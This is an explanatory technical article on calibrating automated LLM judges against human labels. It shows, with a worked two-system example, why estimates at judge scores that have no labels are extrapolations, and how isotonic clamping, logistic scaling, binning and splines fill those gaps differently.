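# Label coverage across the score range: calibrating an automated judge where human labels are missing

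## Judge scores, human labels and the map between them

Calibrating an automated judge means using responses that have both a judge score and a human rating to estimate what rating to expect at each score. The judge is usually a large language model that grades responses against written instructions. Evaluators calibrate it because they want to know how people would rate thousands of responses but can pay people to rate only a few hundred. The calibration therefore depends on which scores the judge gave those few hundred. Label coverage is how well the rated responses span the scores at which the evaluator will use the calibration. If no rated response has a given score, the data contain no direct evidence of how people would rate responses with that score.

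### A cheap judge and a small labelled sample

Human labels cost much more than machine labels, even for simple work. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which compares human and machine annotation for detecting hate speech on TikTok, reports a cost per label of $0.083 for crowd workers and $0.001 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Specialists cost far more. According to *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on testing the reliability of judges, an oncologist's labelling can cost up to $500 an hour, and some tasks take several hours.

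The simplest approach is to have the judge score every response and report the average, but that average is biased. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) works through the pass/fail case. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct responses and 30% of incorrect ones. If a share θ of the responses is correct, the judge will on average pass a share of 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ. A model that is right half the time then scores 0.60 on average, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 0.84. The two kinds of error cancel only at a true accuracy of 0.75. Scoring more responses reduces the random variation in the average but not the bias, which comes from the judge.

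Researchers often defend raw scores by showing that the judge agrees well with human raters on a sample. Arawjo (2026) tested that defence in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, using simulations where the things being compared did not differ, so every significant difference was a false alarm. A sound test at the usual threshold raises a false alarm 5% of the time. With ratings on a Likert scale (such as 1 to 5), false alarms were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which by convention counts as "almost perfect", and they fell back to the proper rate only above 0.99. For a pass/fail judge, higher agreement lowered the risk, but the false-alarm rate could still be about 37% with a score of 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts agreement by chance. A judge can agree closely with humans and still consistently score too high or too low,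 and if that bias differs between the models being compared, it looks like a difference in quality.

Evaluators combine judge scores with human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard layout, in which a large set of responses has only judge scores and a small set has both judge scores and human labels. An estimate from the small set alone is imprecise, and one from the large set alone is biased. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise advises evaluators to validate a judge's outputs against human judgements on a representative sample.

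The labelled responses need to be representative. Arawjo insists that they be chosen purely at random, and the documentation for *CJE*, a software package for calibrating judges, warns users never to choose them by hand. If raters label only the responses that puzzled somebody, the average label at a score of 0.7 will reflect only puzzling responses, and it may be much lower than the average for ordinary responses with the same score.

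How much does the judge add, once an evaluator has paid for some labels? Arawjo gives a formula for the effective number of labels, meaning the number that a study with human labels alone would need for the same precision:

N_eff = m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

Here m is the number of labelled responses, N the number of all scored responses, and ρ the correlation between judge scores and human labels. With 50 labels, 1,000 scored responses and a squared correlation of 0.4, the estimate is as precise as one from about 81 human labels alone. With a squared correlation of 0.6, the equivalent is about 116 labels. Arawjo recommends aiming for a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and giving up on a judge below 0.2. These gains are modest, and they assume that the labels come from the same pool of responses that the evaluator wants to describe. Evaluators can reduce labelling much further by fitting the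 map from scores to labels on one model's responses and reusing it on another model, but this needs stronger assumptions.

### The calibration map

Write S for the judge score of a response and Y for its human label. The calibration map f gives the expected label at each score:

f(s) = E[Y | S = s]

f(s) is the average rating people would give to all the responses that the judge scores at s. If that average is 0.69 at a score of 0.70, then f(0.70) = 0.69. People can't rate every response, so evaluators fit a curve to the labelled pairs they have and use it as f. They usually choose a curve that may only rise as the score rises.

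The map describes groups of responses rather than individual ones. Two responses with a score of 0.70 may have labels of 0.40 and 0.95, and f(0.70) need not be close to either. This is not a problem for estimating an average, but predicting how people would rate one particular response requires a different method.

To get from the map to the mean label of a system (the model, prompt or agent version under evaluation), the evaluator looks up f at the score of each response and averages the results:

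estimated mean label = (1/n) × [f(S₁) + f(S₂) + … + f(Sₙ)]

Chen and colleagues call this "impute-then-average". It works because, by the law of iterated expectations, the overall mean of Y equals the average of its group means, weighted by group size. If the pass/fail judge from before grades 1,000 responses, 500 of them correct, it passes 450 of the correct ones and 150 of the incorrect ones, and fails the other 400. Of the 600 passes, 450 are correct, so f(pass) = 0.75. Of the 400 fails, 50 are correct, so f(fail) = 0.125. The average over all the responses is (600 × 0.75 + 400 × 0.125) / 1,000 = 0.50, which is the true share of correct responses, even though the judge makes as many errors as before. The raw pass rate was 0.60.

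*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) builds its framework (CJE, the method behind the software) on this average. When a system has labels of its own, CJE adds a correction. For each labelled response, it takes the actual label minus the label predicted by a map fitted without that response, and it adds the mean of these differences to the estimate. Without labels, the correction can't be computed, so the estimate depends on the map alone and requires two assumptions. The map must have a trustworthy value at every score the system gets, and it must transfer, meaning that a map learned on one system's responses has zero mean error on another's.

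"Human label" here means whatever rating the evaluator trusts, even if it does not come from a human. In Landesberg and Narayan's main experiment, on 4,961 prompts from the public chatbot-comparison site Chatbot Arena, the judge was a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, and the labels came from GPT-5, which costs about 16 times as much. In a second experiment, on programming problems, automatic tests of the code supplied the labels. The Arena experiment measures how well a calibrated small model recovers a large model's ratings, and the *CJE* documentation states that it is not a validation against people. The documentation also describes an analysis of 29,511 records from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physicians' grades. Two judges overrated responses by 24.5 and 13.0 percentage points, and calibration on 5% of the labels brought the estimates within about 2 points of the physicians'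 overall figure. This analysis is better evidence about human ratings, though it comes from a single retrospective run.

### Two meanings of "coverage"

Label coverage is different from what statisticians call interval coverage, which is how often a confidence interval contains the true value. If an evaluator repeated a whole study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true value.

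Landesberg and Narayan measured interval coverage by running their Arena experiment with 50 random seeds. Intervals around the raw judge average contained the true value in none of the 50 runs. Calibrating the scores but treating the fitted map as exact gave coverage of 15% to 52%, depending on the numbers of responses and labels. Coverage reached about 95% only with both the correction described above and refitting of the map on thousands of random resamples of the data. These figures leave out one of the five systems, a deliberately unhelpful one, for which the map was badly wrong.

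Label coverage describes where on the score scale the human labels lie. Interval coverage is how often a confidence interval contains the true value, and an evaluation can do well on one and badly on the other. The usual confidence interval reflects how much the estimate would change if a different random set of responses had been labelled. If no such set would have included a response scoring below 0.4, the interval cannot reflect how people would judge those responses, even if the same method performed well in a benchmark whose labels spanned the scores.

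### Level claims and ranking claims

An evaluator may want to make a level claim about a system's mean label, such as "people would rate this system 0.72 on average", or a ranking claim that one system is better than another. A company with a minimum standard for release needs a level claim, but one choosing between two candidates may need only a ranking claim.

A level claim requires the map's errors to average out to zero over the system's responses, while a ranking claim requires only that the errors leave the order of the systems unchanged. For example, if the map overrates both systems by 0.05, both levels are wrong but the ranking is right. Landesberg and Narayan report that their map overrated the deliberately unhelpful system by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that this did not change its place in the ranking.

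Rankings are safer than levels only if the map's errors are similar for both systems, or small next to the gap between them. Suppose system X is truly better than system Y by 0.05, but the map overrates Y alone by 0.10 because Y writes long, flattering answers that the judge scores highly. Y would then rank above X. Landesberg and Narayan make the same point about flattering systems.

### Two systems, one with labels

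In this invented example, a team uses an assistant, system A, and is considering a replacement, system B. One automated judge scores both systems' responses from 0 to 1, and human raters use the same scale.

The team picked 200 of A's responses at random and had people label them. The labelled range, from the lowest to the highest judge score with a label, is 0.40 to 0.90. The map fitted to the 200 pairs of judge scores and labels is nearly a straight line, rising from 0.45 at a score of 0.40 to 0.85 at a score of 0.90. For B, the team has 1,000 scored responses and no labels.

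| Judge score | A: labelled responses | B: scored responses | Map at the middle of the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 0 | 50 | no labels |
| 0.1–0.2 | 0 | 50 | no labels |
| 0.2–0.3 | 0 | 50 | no labels |
| 0.3–0.4 | 0 | 0 | no labels |
| 0.4–0.5 | 40 | 75 | 0.49 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 50 | 125 | 0.57 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 50 | 215 | 0.65 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 40 | 280 | 0.73 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 20 | 155 | 0.81 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0 | 0 | no labels |
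| Total | 200 | 1,000 | |

For A, multiplying each bin's count by the map's value in that bin, adding the products and dividing by 200 gives an estimated mean label of 0.63.

This layout is common. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) includes an experiment with the same layout, in which one language model is the incumbent with existing labels and another is the challenger with no labelling budget. The *CJE* software marks estimates for such a challenger as "borrowed calibration".

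B is usually better than A but sometimes fails badly, and the scores show both halves of that description. More than 43% of B's responses score above 0.7, against 30% of A's labelled ones. Altogether 850 of B's responses lie in the labelled range, and the same arithmetic gives them a calibrated mean of 0.68, which is higher than A's 0.63 if the map transfers. The other 150 score below 0.3, where not one of A's labelled responses lies. They make up B's out-of-range share, 15%. B's mean label is therefore

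0.85 × 0.68 + 0.15 × (the mean label of the 150 low-scoring responses)

and the team has no label from which to fill in the last term. What can it say about B's mean label, and can it say that B is better than A?

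## Why an estimate outside the labelled scores is an extrapolation

The sum for B's mean label applies to any system with some responses at unlabelled scores. Call a response covered if raters have labelled responses at or near its score, and let q be the share of a system's responses that are uncovered. The system's mean label V is then

V = (1 − q) · E[Y | covered] + q · E[Y | uncovered]

This only splits an average into two groups, so it holds for any data. For B, q is 0.15, and the first term comes to about 0.58 if the map transfers. If the team labelled another 2,000 of A's responses, all scoring between 0.40 and 0.90, it would know the first term more precisely but would learn nothing about the second.

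An error of 0.4 in the mean of the uncovered responses moves V by 0.4q, so the error matters less when q is small. V moves by 0.06 for B, but would move by only 0.004 for a system with 1% of its responses uncovered.

### Two maps that fit the labels equally well

Two candidate maps for the team's data both follow the fitted line across the labelled range. Below 0.40, the first map stays level at 0.45. The second drops to 0.10 as the score decreases to 0.30, and stays at 0.10 for all lower scores. Neither map falls as the score rises, so both are legitimate calibration maps.

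On A's 200 labelled responses the two maps make identical predictions, so they tie on any measure of fit. The level map assigns B's 150 low-scoring responses a mean of 0.45, which gives B a mean of 0.65, but the steep map assigns them 0.10, which gives B 0.59. A's mean is 0.63, so the level map puts B ahead and the steep map puts A ahead. More labels between 0.40 and 0.90 can't help choose between the maps, because they agree throughout that range.

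Statisticians call this a failure of identification. Data identify a quantity if perfect knowledge of everything observable, with no sampling error, would leave only one possible value for it. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) defines extrapolation as inference about a function such as f at values that the conditioning variable (here the judge score) never takes in the population the data come from. The paper shows that, without further assumptions, the data do not identify the function at those values.

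Pfister and Bühlmann sort the assumptions that people add into three groups. An analyst can assume a formula for the whole curve, such as a straight line, or a general property, such as smoothness or never falling. The third group relies on a known mechanism, such as a law of physics, but nobody has one for language-model judges. Their own proposal is in the second group. It assumes that the slope outside the data stays within the range of slopes found inside. A's map rises at a nearly constant 0.8 per unit of score, so this assumption would extend the line almost straight. B's low-scoring responses would then have a mean of about 0.25, and B as a whole would have a mean of 0.62. The labels give no reason to prefer this third estimate to the other two.

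A fitted model returns a number at any score, even where there are no labels, so it is easy to overlook the assumption behind that number. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) states that using a model requires the analyst to assume it is correct in the region that has no data.

### Positivity and missing at random

The step from labelled responses to a system's mean rests on two conditions. Write L = 1 for a response that has a label. Then

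E[Y] = Σ E[Y | S = s] · P(S = s)

E[Y] = Σ E[Y | S = s, L = 1] · P(S = s)

where both sums run over all the scores the system gets. The first line averages the expected label over the scores. The second replaces "all responses with score s" by "the labelled responses with score s", the only ones whose labels anybody has seen.

That replacement is valid if labels are missing at random, which means that among responses with the same score, whether a response has a label is unrelated to what its label is or would be. *Doubly weighted M-estimation for nonrandom assignment and missing outcomes* (2020) describes this as the cases with missing outcomes "do not differ systematically" from the observed ones after accounting for the known variables. The condition allows a team to label more responses at some scores than at others, but not to pick out the puzzling responses within a score. It also rules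 out some unintended selection, such as when crowdworkers decline to rate highly sensitive content, an example from *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025). If the sensitive responses at a score of 0.5 are also the worse ones, the labels at 0.5 are too favourable, however many there are.

Positivity requires P(L = 1 | S = s) to be above zero at every score where the evaluator will use the map. Landesberg and Narayan likewise require it for CJE only "on the support where calibration will be applied". Positivity fails if the system under evaluation gets a score that had no chance of a label. At such a score, E[Y | S = s, L = 1] is an average over an empty set, so the second line of the derivation is undefined.

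Neither condition can replace the other. *A case study of causal mediation using Bayesian nonparametrics and semiparametric corrections* (2026) says of incomplete medical and social data in general that missing at random is not enough without positivity, because there are "no observed counterparts from which to impute the missing values". A team could choose which items to label entirely at random and still have no basis for an estimate at scores it left out of the draw.

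This happened to the team with systems A and B. Chen and colleagues assume that responses are chosen for labelling at random, independently of score or label. Every score in the pool then has the same chance of a label, so positivity holds automatically. The team met this assumption for A, but the pool contained only A's responses, so positivity was not guaranteed for scores that only B gets. Much of the statistical theory for calibrated judges assumes a single pool labelled at random, so it doesn't cover such gaps.

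Adjusting for more variables makes the missing-at-random assumption more plausible, but it also makes positivity harder to satisfy. If the map uses response length as well as score, as Landesberg and Narayan recommend, the labels may cover every score and every length but include no short response with a high score. The team then needs either labels for that combination or a model that estimates it from the other labels.

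### Beyond the ends, inside a gap, and where labels are thin

Labels can be missing beyond either end of the labelled range, as for B below 0.40, or from a gap inside it, as would happen if a judge's scores for A were all near 0.5 or 0.9. Estimating in either region is extrapolation by Pfister and Bühlmann's definition because there are no data at those scores, even if an interior gap has labels on both sides.

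In a sparse region, by contrast, the chance of a label is low but not zero, so the data identify the map and the problem is variance. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish these as problems of identifiability and estimability. Their example of an identifiability problem is the average effect of pregnancy on heart disease across everyone in the United States, many of whom cannot become pregnant. A larger survey would not solve this problem, though it usually helps when a sample lacks some kind of person only by chance.

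An empty stretch of a histogram can mean that A never scores in that range or that the sample missed the few responses that do. Zivich and colleagues show the same ambiguity in a table of patients with one empty cell, which two different populations could have produced. In one, patients of that type can never go without the treatment. In the other, 1% of them do, and the sample missed them. If 1% of A's responses scored below 0.3, a random sample of 200 would contain none of them about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), and 2,000 labels would include about 20. If A never scores that low, no number of labels from A will help. Evaluators can check this more easily than epidemiologists can, because judge scores are easy to collect. The team can score several thousand more of A's responses and see whether any score below 0.3.

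When scores are continuous, the distinction between a gap and a sparse region is partly a matter of judgement. Almost no exact score, such as 0.7312, will have its own label, so every map relies on labels at neighbouring scores. Using labels 0.01 away is ordinary smoothing. B's low-scoring responses lie between 0.1 and 0.4 below the nearest label, which is a long distance over which to assume smoothness on a scale from 0 to 1.

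Suppose that A had only two labelled responses below 0.3, that the expected label is roughly constant across that range, and that individual labels vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.2. The estimated mean for B's 150 responses in that range then has a standard error of 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.14, which adds about 0.02 to the uncertainty of B's overall mean. With 20 labels, it would add less than 0.01. That difference matters when comparing 0.63 with a nearby score, but the team at least knows that more labels would reduce the uncertainty.

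Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for estimators that weight each label by 1/π, where π is its chance of selection. Relying on the judge for the unlabelled responses adds a variance term that multiplies the squared prediction error by (1/π − 1). This multiplier is 1 when half the responses at a score have labels, 9 when one in ten do, and 99 when one in a hundred do. At π = 0, where a sparsely labelled region becomes a gap with no labels, the multiplier is undefined. *Double Robust Semi-Supervised Inference for the Mean* (2021) studies a labelling chance that shrinks towards zero and still estimates the mean.

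Inverse weighting can give impossible estimates when some cases had a very small chance of being observed. Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, ran 1,000 simulated studies of 1,000 people each, and in one of them a single observed person had an estimated chance of observation below 1 in 17,000. If the outcome had been yes-or-no and that person a yes, simple inverse weighting would have put the population share of yeses above 17, when a share cannot exceed 1. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) advises against deleting such cases, because the observed cases that were least likely to be observed carry the best information about the unobserved ones. For an automated judge, these are the few human labels at rare scores.

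### What a rising map adds

The rule that the map can only rise with the score limits the possible values where there are no labels, but only if the real relation follows the rule too.

If A had no labels between 0.60 and 0.70, the fitted line would pass through 0.61 at the lower edge of the gap and 0.69 at the upper edge. Sampling error aside, every expected label inside the gap would have to lie between those two values, so the gap would still be unidentified, but the remaining doubt would be small. Below 0.40, there are labels on only one side. The expected label there can't exceed 0.45, but it could be as low as 0, the bottom of the rating scale, without contradicting the data. Above 0.90, the expected label can't be below 0.85, but it could be as high as the top of the scale. Interior gaps are therefore usually less dangerous than outer regions, unless the map climbs steeply across them.

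Landesberg and Narayan call the rule a regularization choice, adopted to keep the fit stable, and say explicitly that it is not an identification assumption. They also recommend a two-stage method partly because the average label does not always rise with the raw score. An evaluator who uses the rule to limit the values in a gap relies on it far more heavily, and does so where there are no labels to test it. The rule could easily fail at the bottom of the scale. If a judge gives 0.1 to short refusals of dangerous requests and people rate those refusals 0.8, the ceiling of 0.45 is wrong.

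### Why held-out error misses the gap

Testing a fitted model on held-out data, the standard check, can't measure the map's error outside the labelled scores. The team could fit its map on 160 of the 200 labelled responses and test it on the other 40, but those 40 also score between 0.40 and 0.90. The level map and the steep map would get exactly the same test error however the team split the data, because no test set would include scores outside that range.

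This problem is well known in machine learning as underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found, in applications from medical imaging to language processing, that one training procedure can produce many models with equally strong held-out performance that behave very differently in use. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) formally defines underspecification by counting the ways to fit the training data that lead to different predictions elsewhere. Those models have many inputs and millions of parameters, but even a judge's calibration map with a single input is underspecified wherever labels are absent.

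A more demanding test would hide the labels for a block of scores instead of a random sample. The team could remove the 40 labels between 0.40 and 0.50, fit the line to the other 160, and extend it to see how well it predicts the removed labels. In this example it would predict them well, which is some evidence for the straight line over a distance of 0.1, just inside the labelled range. It is weak evidence about responses scoring 0.05, which may be failures of a kind that A never produces.

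Robins and colleagues showed that a good result can be misleading. In a published simulation, a plain regression had predicted missing outcomes better than more elaborate methods, even though many of the missing cases lay far from the observed ones. When they reran the simulation with the missing and observed outcomes swapped, every elaborate method they tried had less bias and lower overall error than the regression. They attribute the regression's original success to "luck" in the direction of extrapolation, and add that with real data an analyst generally can't tell which of the two cases applies.

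### Why the residual correction misses it too

The correction that CJE adds when a system has labels of its own cannot fill the gap either. With the residuals written as Y − f(S), the general form of the corrected estimate is

V̂ = (1/n) Σ [ f(Sᵢ) + (Lᵢ / e(Sᵢ)) · (Yᵢ − f(Sᵢ)) ]

where e(s) is the chance that a response with score s has a label, and f in the residual is again fitted without response i. For an unlabelled response Lᵢ is 0 and the second term vanishes. The labelled responses, with their weights, stand in for their unlabelled neighbours. Where no response has a label, there is nothing to do the standing in, and the estimate there is just f.

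The map's total error splits in the same way as the mean:

V − E[f(S)] = (1 − q) · E[Y − f(S) | covered] + q · E[Y − f(S) | uncovered]

The correction only accounts for the map's error in the score range that has labels. Suppose the team only labels B's responses with scores between 0.40 and 0.90, and the map is accurate there. The residuals average zero, so the correction is zero. If the map predicts 0.45 for every score below 0.40, but the true mean of the 150 responses there (15% of B's total) is 0.10, the estimate for B remains too high by 0.15 × 0.35 ≈ 0.05.

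The plain average residual, which Landesberg and Narayan use when labelling is roughly uniform, can mislead in another way. If B's covered responses had an average residual of −0.02, the correction would also lower the estimate for the uncovered responses by 0.02, even though none of them has a human label.

Statisticians call such estimators doubly robust because they are valid if either the map or the model of the labelling chances is correct. Kim notes that evaluators set those chances themselves, unlike in most missing-data problems, so the estimate is valid even with a bad map. But the estimator divides by the chance of a label, which is impossible where that chance is zero. If the team draws its labels at random from all of B's responses, the estimate is again valid even with a bad map. Fifty such labels would include, on average, seven or eight from the responses scoring below 0.3.

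## How calibration methods fill in scores that have no labels

The team's estimate for B's 150 low-scoring responses depends on how its calibration method handles scores below 0.40, and common methods differ enough there to change which system looks better.

### Isotonic regression

Among all maps that never fall as the score rises, isotonic regression picks the one with the smallest squared error on the labels. According to *Isotonic Regression*, an example in the documentation of the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, the benefit of the method is that it assumes nothing about the shape of the relation except that it never falls.

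Software usually finds the map with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which sorts the labelled responses by judge score and works upwards. Whenever a label is lower than the value before it, the algorithm merges the two into a block and gives both their average. If that average is lower than the value of the preceding block, it merges those too, and continues until no value is lower than the one before it.

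Suppose the team had only eight labels for A:

| Judge score | Human label | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The first two labels are in the wrong order, so both get 0.45. The next three (0.55, 0.66 and 0.70) already rise, so the algorithm doesn't change them until it reaches 0.59. Merging 0.59 with 0.70 gives 0.645, which is still below 0.66, so the algorithm merges 0.66, 0.70 and 0.59, and all three get 0.65. The last two labels fall from 0.90 to 0.80, so both get 0.85.

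The fitted value in each block is the average of that block's labels, so the fitted values have the same overall mean as the labels, 0.6375. Landesberg and Narayan call this property mean preservation and build CJE's calibration on it. It applies only to the responses the team labelled. B's scores have a different distribution, so a map that reproduces A's mean exactly can still get B's mean wrong.

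### Gaps between labels

None of the eight labels falls between scores of 0.72 and 0.84, and the fitted value rises from 0.65 to 0.85 across that gap. Isotonic regression does not determine the values inside the gap, because every rising curve that joins the two sides fits the labels equally well.

The choice therefore depends on the software. scikit-learn draws straight lines between the fitted points, so a response that scores 0.78 gets 0.75. A program that uses a step function would give that response 0.65 if the step comes at the end of the gap, or 0.85 if it comes at the start. If 20% of a system's responses scored in the gap, the two step functions would give the system means that differ by 0.04, even with the same labels and the same fit.

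The straight line is the more cautious choice. If the relation rises and the values on both sides are right, the line is off by at most 0.10 in the middle of the gap, while a staircase could be off by 0.20.

### Clamping beyond the last label

There are no labels below 0.40, so we can't interpolate between two labels there. The simplest solution is clamping, which gives every score outside the labeled range the fitted value at the nearest label. With clamping, A's map gives 0.45 for every score from 0 to 0.40.

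scikit-learn's *IsotonicRegression* lists three settings for scores outside the labelled range. "Clip" clamps them, "raise" stops the program with an error, and "nan" returns "not a number", a marker for a missing value. The default is "nan" in version 1.9, dated June in scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026). In pycalib, a library for calibrating classifiers, *IsotonicRegression* has the same three settings but defaults to "clip", so a team that switches from scikit-learn to pycalib can start clamping scores without choosing to.

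The "nan" default is easy to undo by accident because some data-analysis tools, including Python's pandas, skip missing values when they compute a mean. B's mean would then be 0.68, the average of its 850 covered responses. This assumes that the 150 low-scoring responses are as good as the rest, and it gives B an even higher mean than clamping does. The "raise" option is less convenient, but the team can't overlook it.

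The same class has an option for a minimum predicted value, but setting it to 0 only stops the map from going below 0 and doesn't pull it down towards 0. The team could pull it down by adding a label of 0 at a score of 0, but that invented label would decide the result. The software would draw a line from there to 0.45 at a score of 0.40, which gives 0.17 at a score of 0.15 and a mean of about 0.60 for B.

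Landesberg and Narayan are inconsistent about whether any of this is extrapolation. They write in their background section that isotonic regression "avoids extrapolation". In their limitations section, they write that it "flattens at the boundary" when a system's scores fall outside the labelled range, and they list extrapolation beyond that range as one of three ways calibration can fail.

The first statement is true only in a narrow sense. A clamped map never returns a value outside the range of its fitted values, so it can't produce an absurd rating such as −0.2 or 1.4, as a straight line can. But clamping still extrapolates, because it extends the map by a constant, and scikit-learn's own example uses the term "clipping" extrapolation. It assumes that ratings stop changing beyond the labelled scores, and there is no obvious reason they would. The lowest labelled score is 0.40 because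 of which responses A happened to produce and the team happened to draw. With one more label at 0.36, the flat stretch would start at 0.36 instead.

For B, the choice between clamping and extending the fitted line matters a lot. The line gives 0.25 at a score of 0.15, the average score of the 150 responses.

Clamping: 0.85 × 0.68 + 0.15 × 0.45 = 0.6455

Straight line: 0.85 × 0.68 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.6155, or about 0.616

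A's mean is 0.63, so B scores higher than A with clamping and lower with the line, though nothing else differs between the two calculations. CJE's confidence intervals wouldn't reveal the problem, because every map refitted on resampled labels would also be flat below its lowest label.

### The direction of the error

If the expected label never falls as the score rises, the direction of clamping's error is predictable. Responses below the labelled range can't have a higher expected label than responses at its lower edge, so clamping overrates them or gets them right. Above the range the opposite holds. Leaving sampling error aside, the estimate for a system is too high by

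q_low · [f(s_min) − μ_low] − q_high · [μ_high − f(s_max)]

s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest labelled scores, q_low and q_high are the shares of the system's responses that score below and above that range, and μ_low and μ_high are the true mean labels of those responses. Neither bracket can be negative if the mean label rises with the judge's score. Clamping therefore overestimates a system with unusually low scores and underestimates one with unusually high scores.

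The two errors can differ in size. If the straight line is right, clamping overrates B by 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03. Another system might have 20% of its responses spread evenly between 0.90 and 1.0. The line would give those responses 0.89 on average and clamping gives them 0.85, so clamping underrates the system by only 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.008. Clamping can also be off by at most 0.15 at the top of the scale, compared with 0.45 at the bottom.

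The error at the top could still mislead a team that keeps using A's labels while its systems improve. The clamped map assigns no response more than 0.85, so as more responses score above 0.90, the estimated means level off, even if people would rate each new system higher than the last.

In their programming experiment, Landesberg and Narayan fitted the map on code from OpenAI's GPT-4o and applied it to a system that deliberately wrote buggy code. That system passed 56% of its tests, and the map overrated it by a large margin, 0.28. They attribute this error to having few labels at the bottom of the scale, because 31% of the system's scores fell below the tenth percentile of GPT-4o's scores.

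Sparse labels probably explain only part of the 0.28 error. If the low-scoring 31% of the code accounted for all of it, the calibration map must have overrated that code by 0.90 on average (0.28 / 0.31). Nearly all of that code would have to fail while the map predicted that nearly all of it would pass. More likely, some of the error came from higher scores, where labels were plentiful but the judge had scored buggy code as if it worked.

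This all assumes that human ratings rise with the judge's score. Where they don't, as with refusals that the judge scores low but people rate highly, clamping can underestimate the human ratings instead.

### Thin labels at the ends

Clamping uses the fitted value at the last label for a whole stretch of the scale, and isotonic regression is least stable at exactly that point. The value at the lowest labelled score is the smallest average one can get by starting with the lowest-scoring response and adding the next ones in order:

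f(s₁) = the minimum over k of (Y₁ + … + Y_k) / k

In the table of eight labels, the first label is 0.50, the first two average 0.45 and the first three average 0.48. The fitted value at the bottom of the range is the smallest average, 0.45. At the top of the range, the fitted value is the largest of the averages that start from the last label and count down.

Because the formula takes a minimum, an unusually low label on the lowest-scoring response affects the end value more than an unusually high one. If that response had a label of 0.20 instead of 0.50, it would form its own block, and the end value would drop from 0.45 to 0.20. If its label were 0.80, the algorithm would merge it with the next two responses and average their labels, so the end value would rise only to 0.58.

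If the team clamped at 0.20, B's mean would be 0.608, and a single rating would make A win again. With 200 labels, the lowest block will usually contain more than one response, but the algorithm doesn't require this.

Random error thus tends to make the fitted value too low at the bottom end and too high at the top. This partly cancels the error from clamping, but the labels aren't enough to determine by how much. Averaging the labels of the 20 lowest-scoring responses before fitting would make the end value steadier, but would also raise it slightly, because the average would include responses that score well above 0.40.

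### Other calibration methods below the last label

The next table shows how several methods treat B's low-scoring responses. All the estimates use the fitted line's values between 0.40 and 0.90, so that they differ only in how they treat those responses.

| Method | Assumption below 0.40 | Value at 0.15 | B's estimated mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression with clamping | Ratings stop falling at the last label | 0.45 | 0.646 |
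| Five bins with 40 labels each | Low scores belong in the lowest bin | 0.49 | 0.652 |
| Gaussian process with a short length scale | Ratings return to A's average | about 0.63 | about 0.67 |
| Straight line | Ratings keep falling at the same rate | 0.25 | 0.616 |
| Natural spline | Ratings keep the slope they had at the last label | 0.25 | 0.616 |
| Logistic curve | Ratings follow an S-shaped formula | 0.24 | 0.614 |

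The top three put B ahead of A, and the bottom three put A ahead.

**Straight line.** Much like Pfister and Bühlmann's proposal, a straight line assumes that the trend among the labelled responses continues where there are no labels. It can predict values outside the rating scale. A's line happens to stay within the scale, running from 0.13 at a score of 0 to 0.93 at a score of 1.

**Logistic (Platt) scaling.** This method fits the formula

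f(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bs))

which stays between 0 and 1 and flattens out near both. The curve through the end points of A's map has a ≈ −1.75 and b ≈ 3.87, which gives about 0.24 at a score of 0.15. Fitting the curve to the map's values in the five labelled bins, instead of forcing it through the end points, also gives 0.24.

The line and the logistic curve nearly coincide over the middle of the rating scale, and both extend the trend from the labelled responses into a region where nobody has checked it. Both could therefore be wrong in the same direction, so their close agreement is not evidence that B's responses deserve about 0.25.

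Logistic scaling is the default in scikit-learn's *CalibratedClassifierCV*, the library's main tool for calibrating classifiers. A copy of the library's source code on GitVerse, a code-hosting site, shows that the method applies its formula to any score without checking whether the score falls in the labelled range. It therefore returns an ordinary-looking number for B's low scores, whereas scikit-learn's isotonic class returns a missing value by default. The logistic code also treats every label above zero as a pass, which suits pass/fail labels, but a team with ratings such as 0.45 needs a different logistic fit.

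**Histogram binning** divides the scores into bins and gives every score in a bin that bin's average label. If the bins have equal width, those below 0.40 contain no labels, so someone has to choose their values. If the bins have equal numbers of labels, the lowest bin normally also covers every score below the labeled range. With 40 labels per bin, the lowest bin averages 0.49, so all of B's low-scoring responses get 0.49. This is also clamping, but the average includes responses scoring up to 0.50, so it overstates B's quality even more.

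Empty bins are also easy to miss on a plot. The GitVerse copy shows that scikit-learn's calibration curves omit them and connect the remaining points with straight lines, even across gaps between them.

**Splines.** A spline joins several polynomials smoothly, and its behaviour beyond the data depends on the type. A natural spline continues as a straight line. An ordinary cubic spline continues the last cubic piece, which can produce large errors. Suppose the last piece starts at 0.50 and bends away from A's line by 10 × (0.50 − s)³. At a score of 0.40 the difference is 0.01, too small to notice among real labels. At 0.15 it is 0.43, so the spline returns either 0.68 or −0.18, depending on the direction of the bend, where the line returns 0.25.

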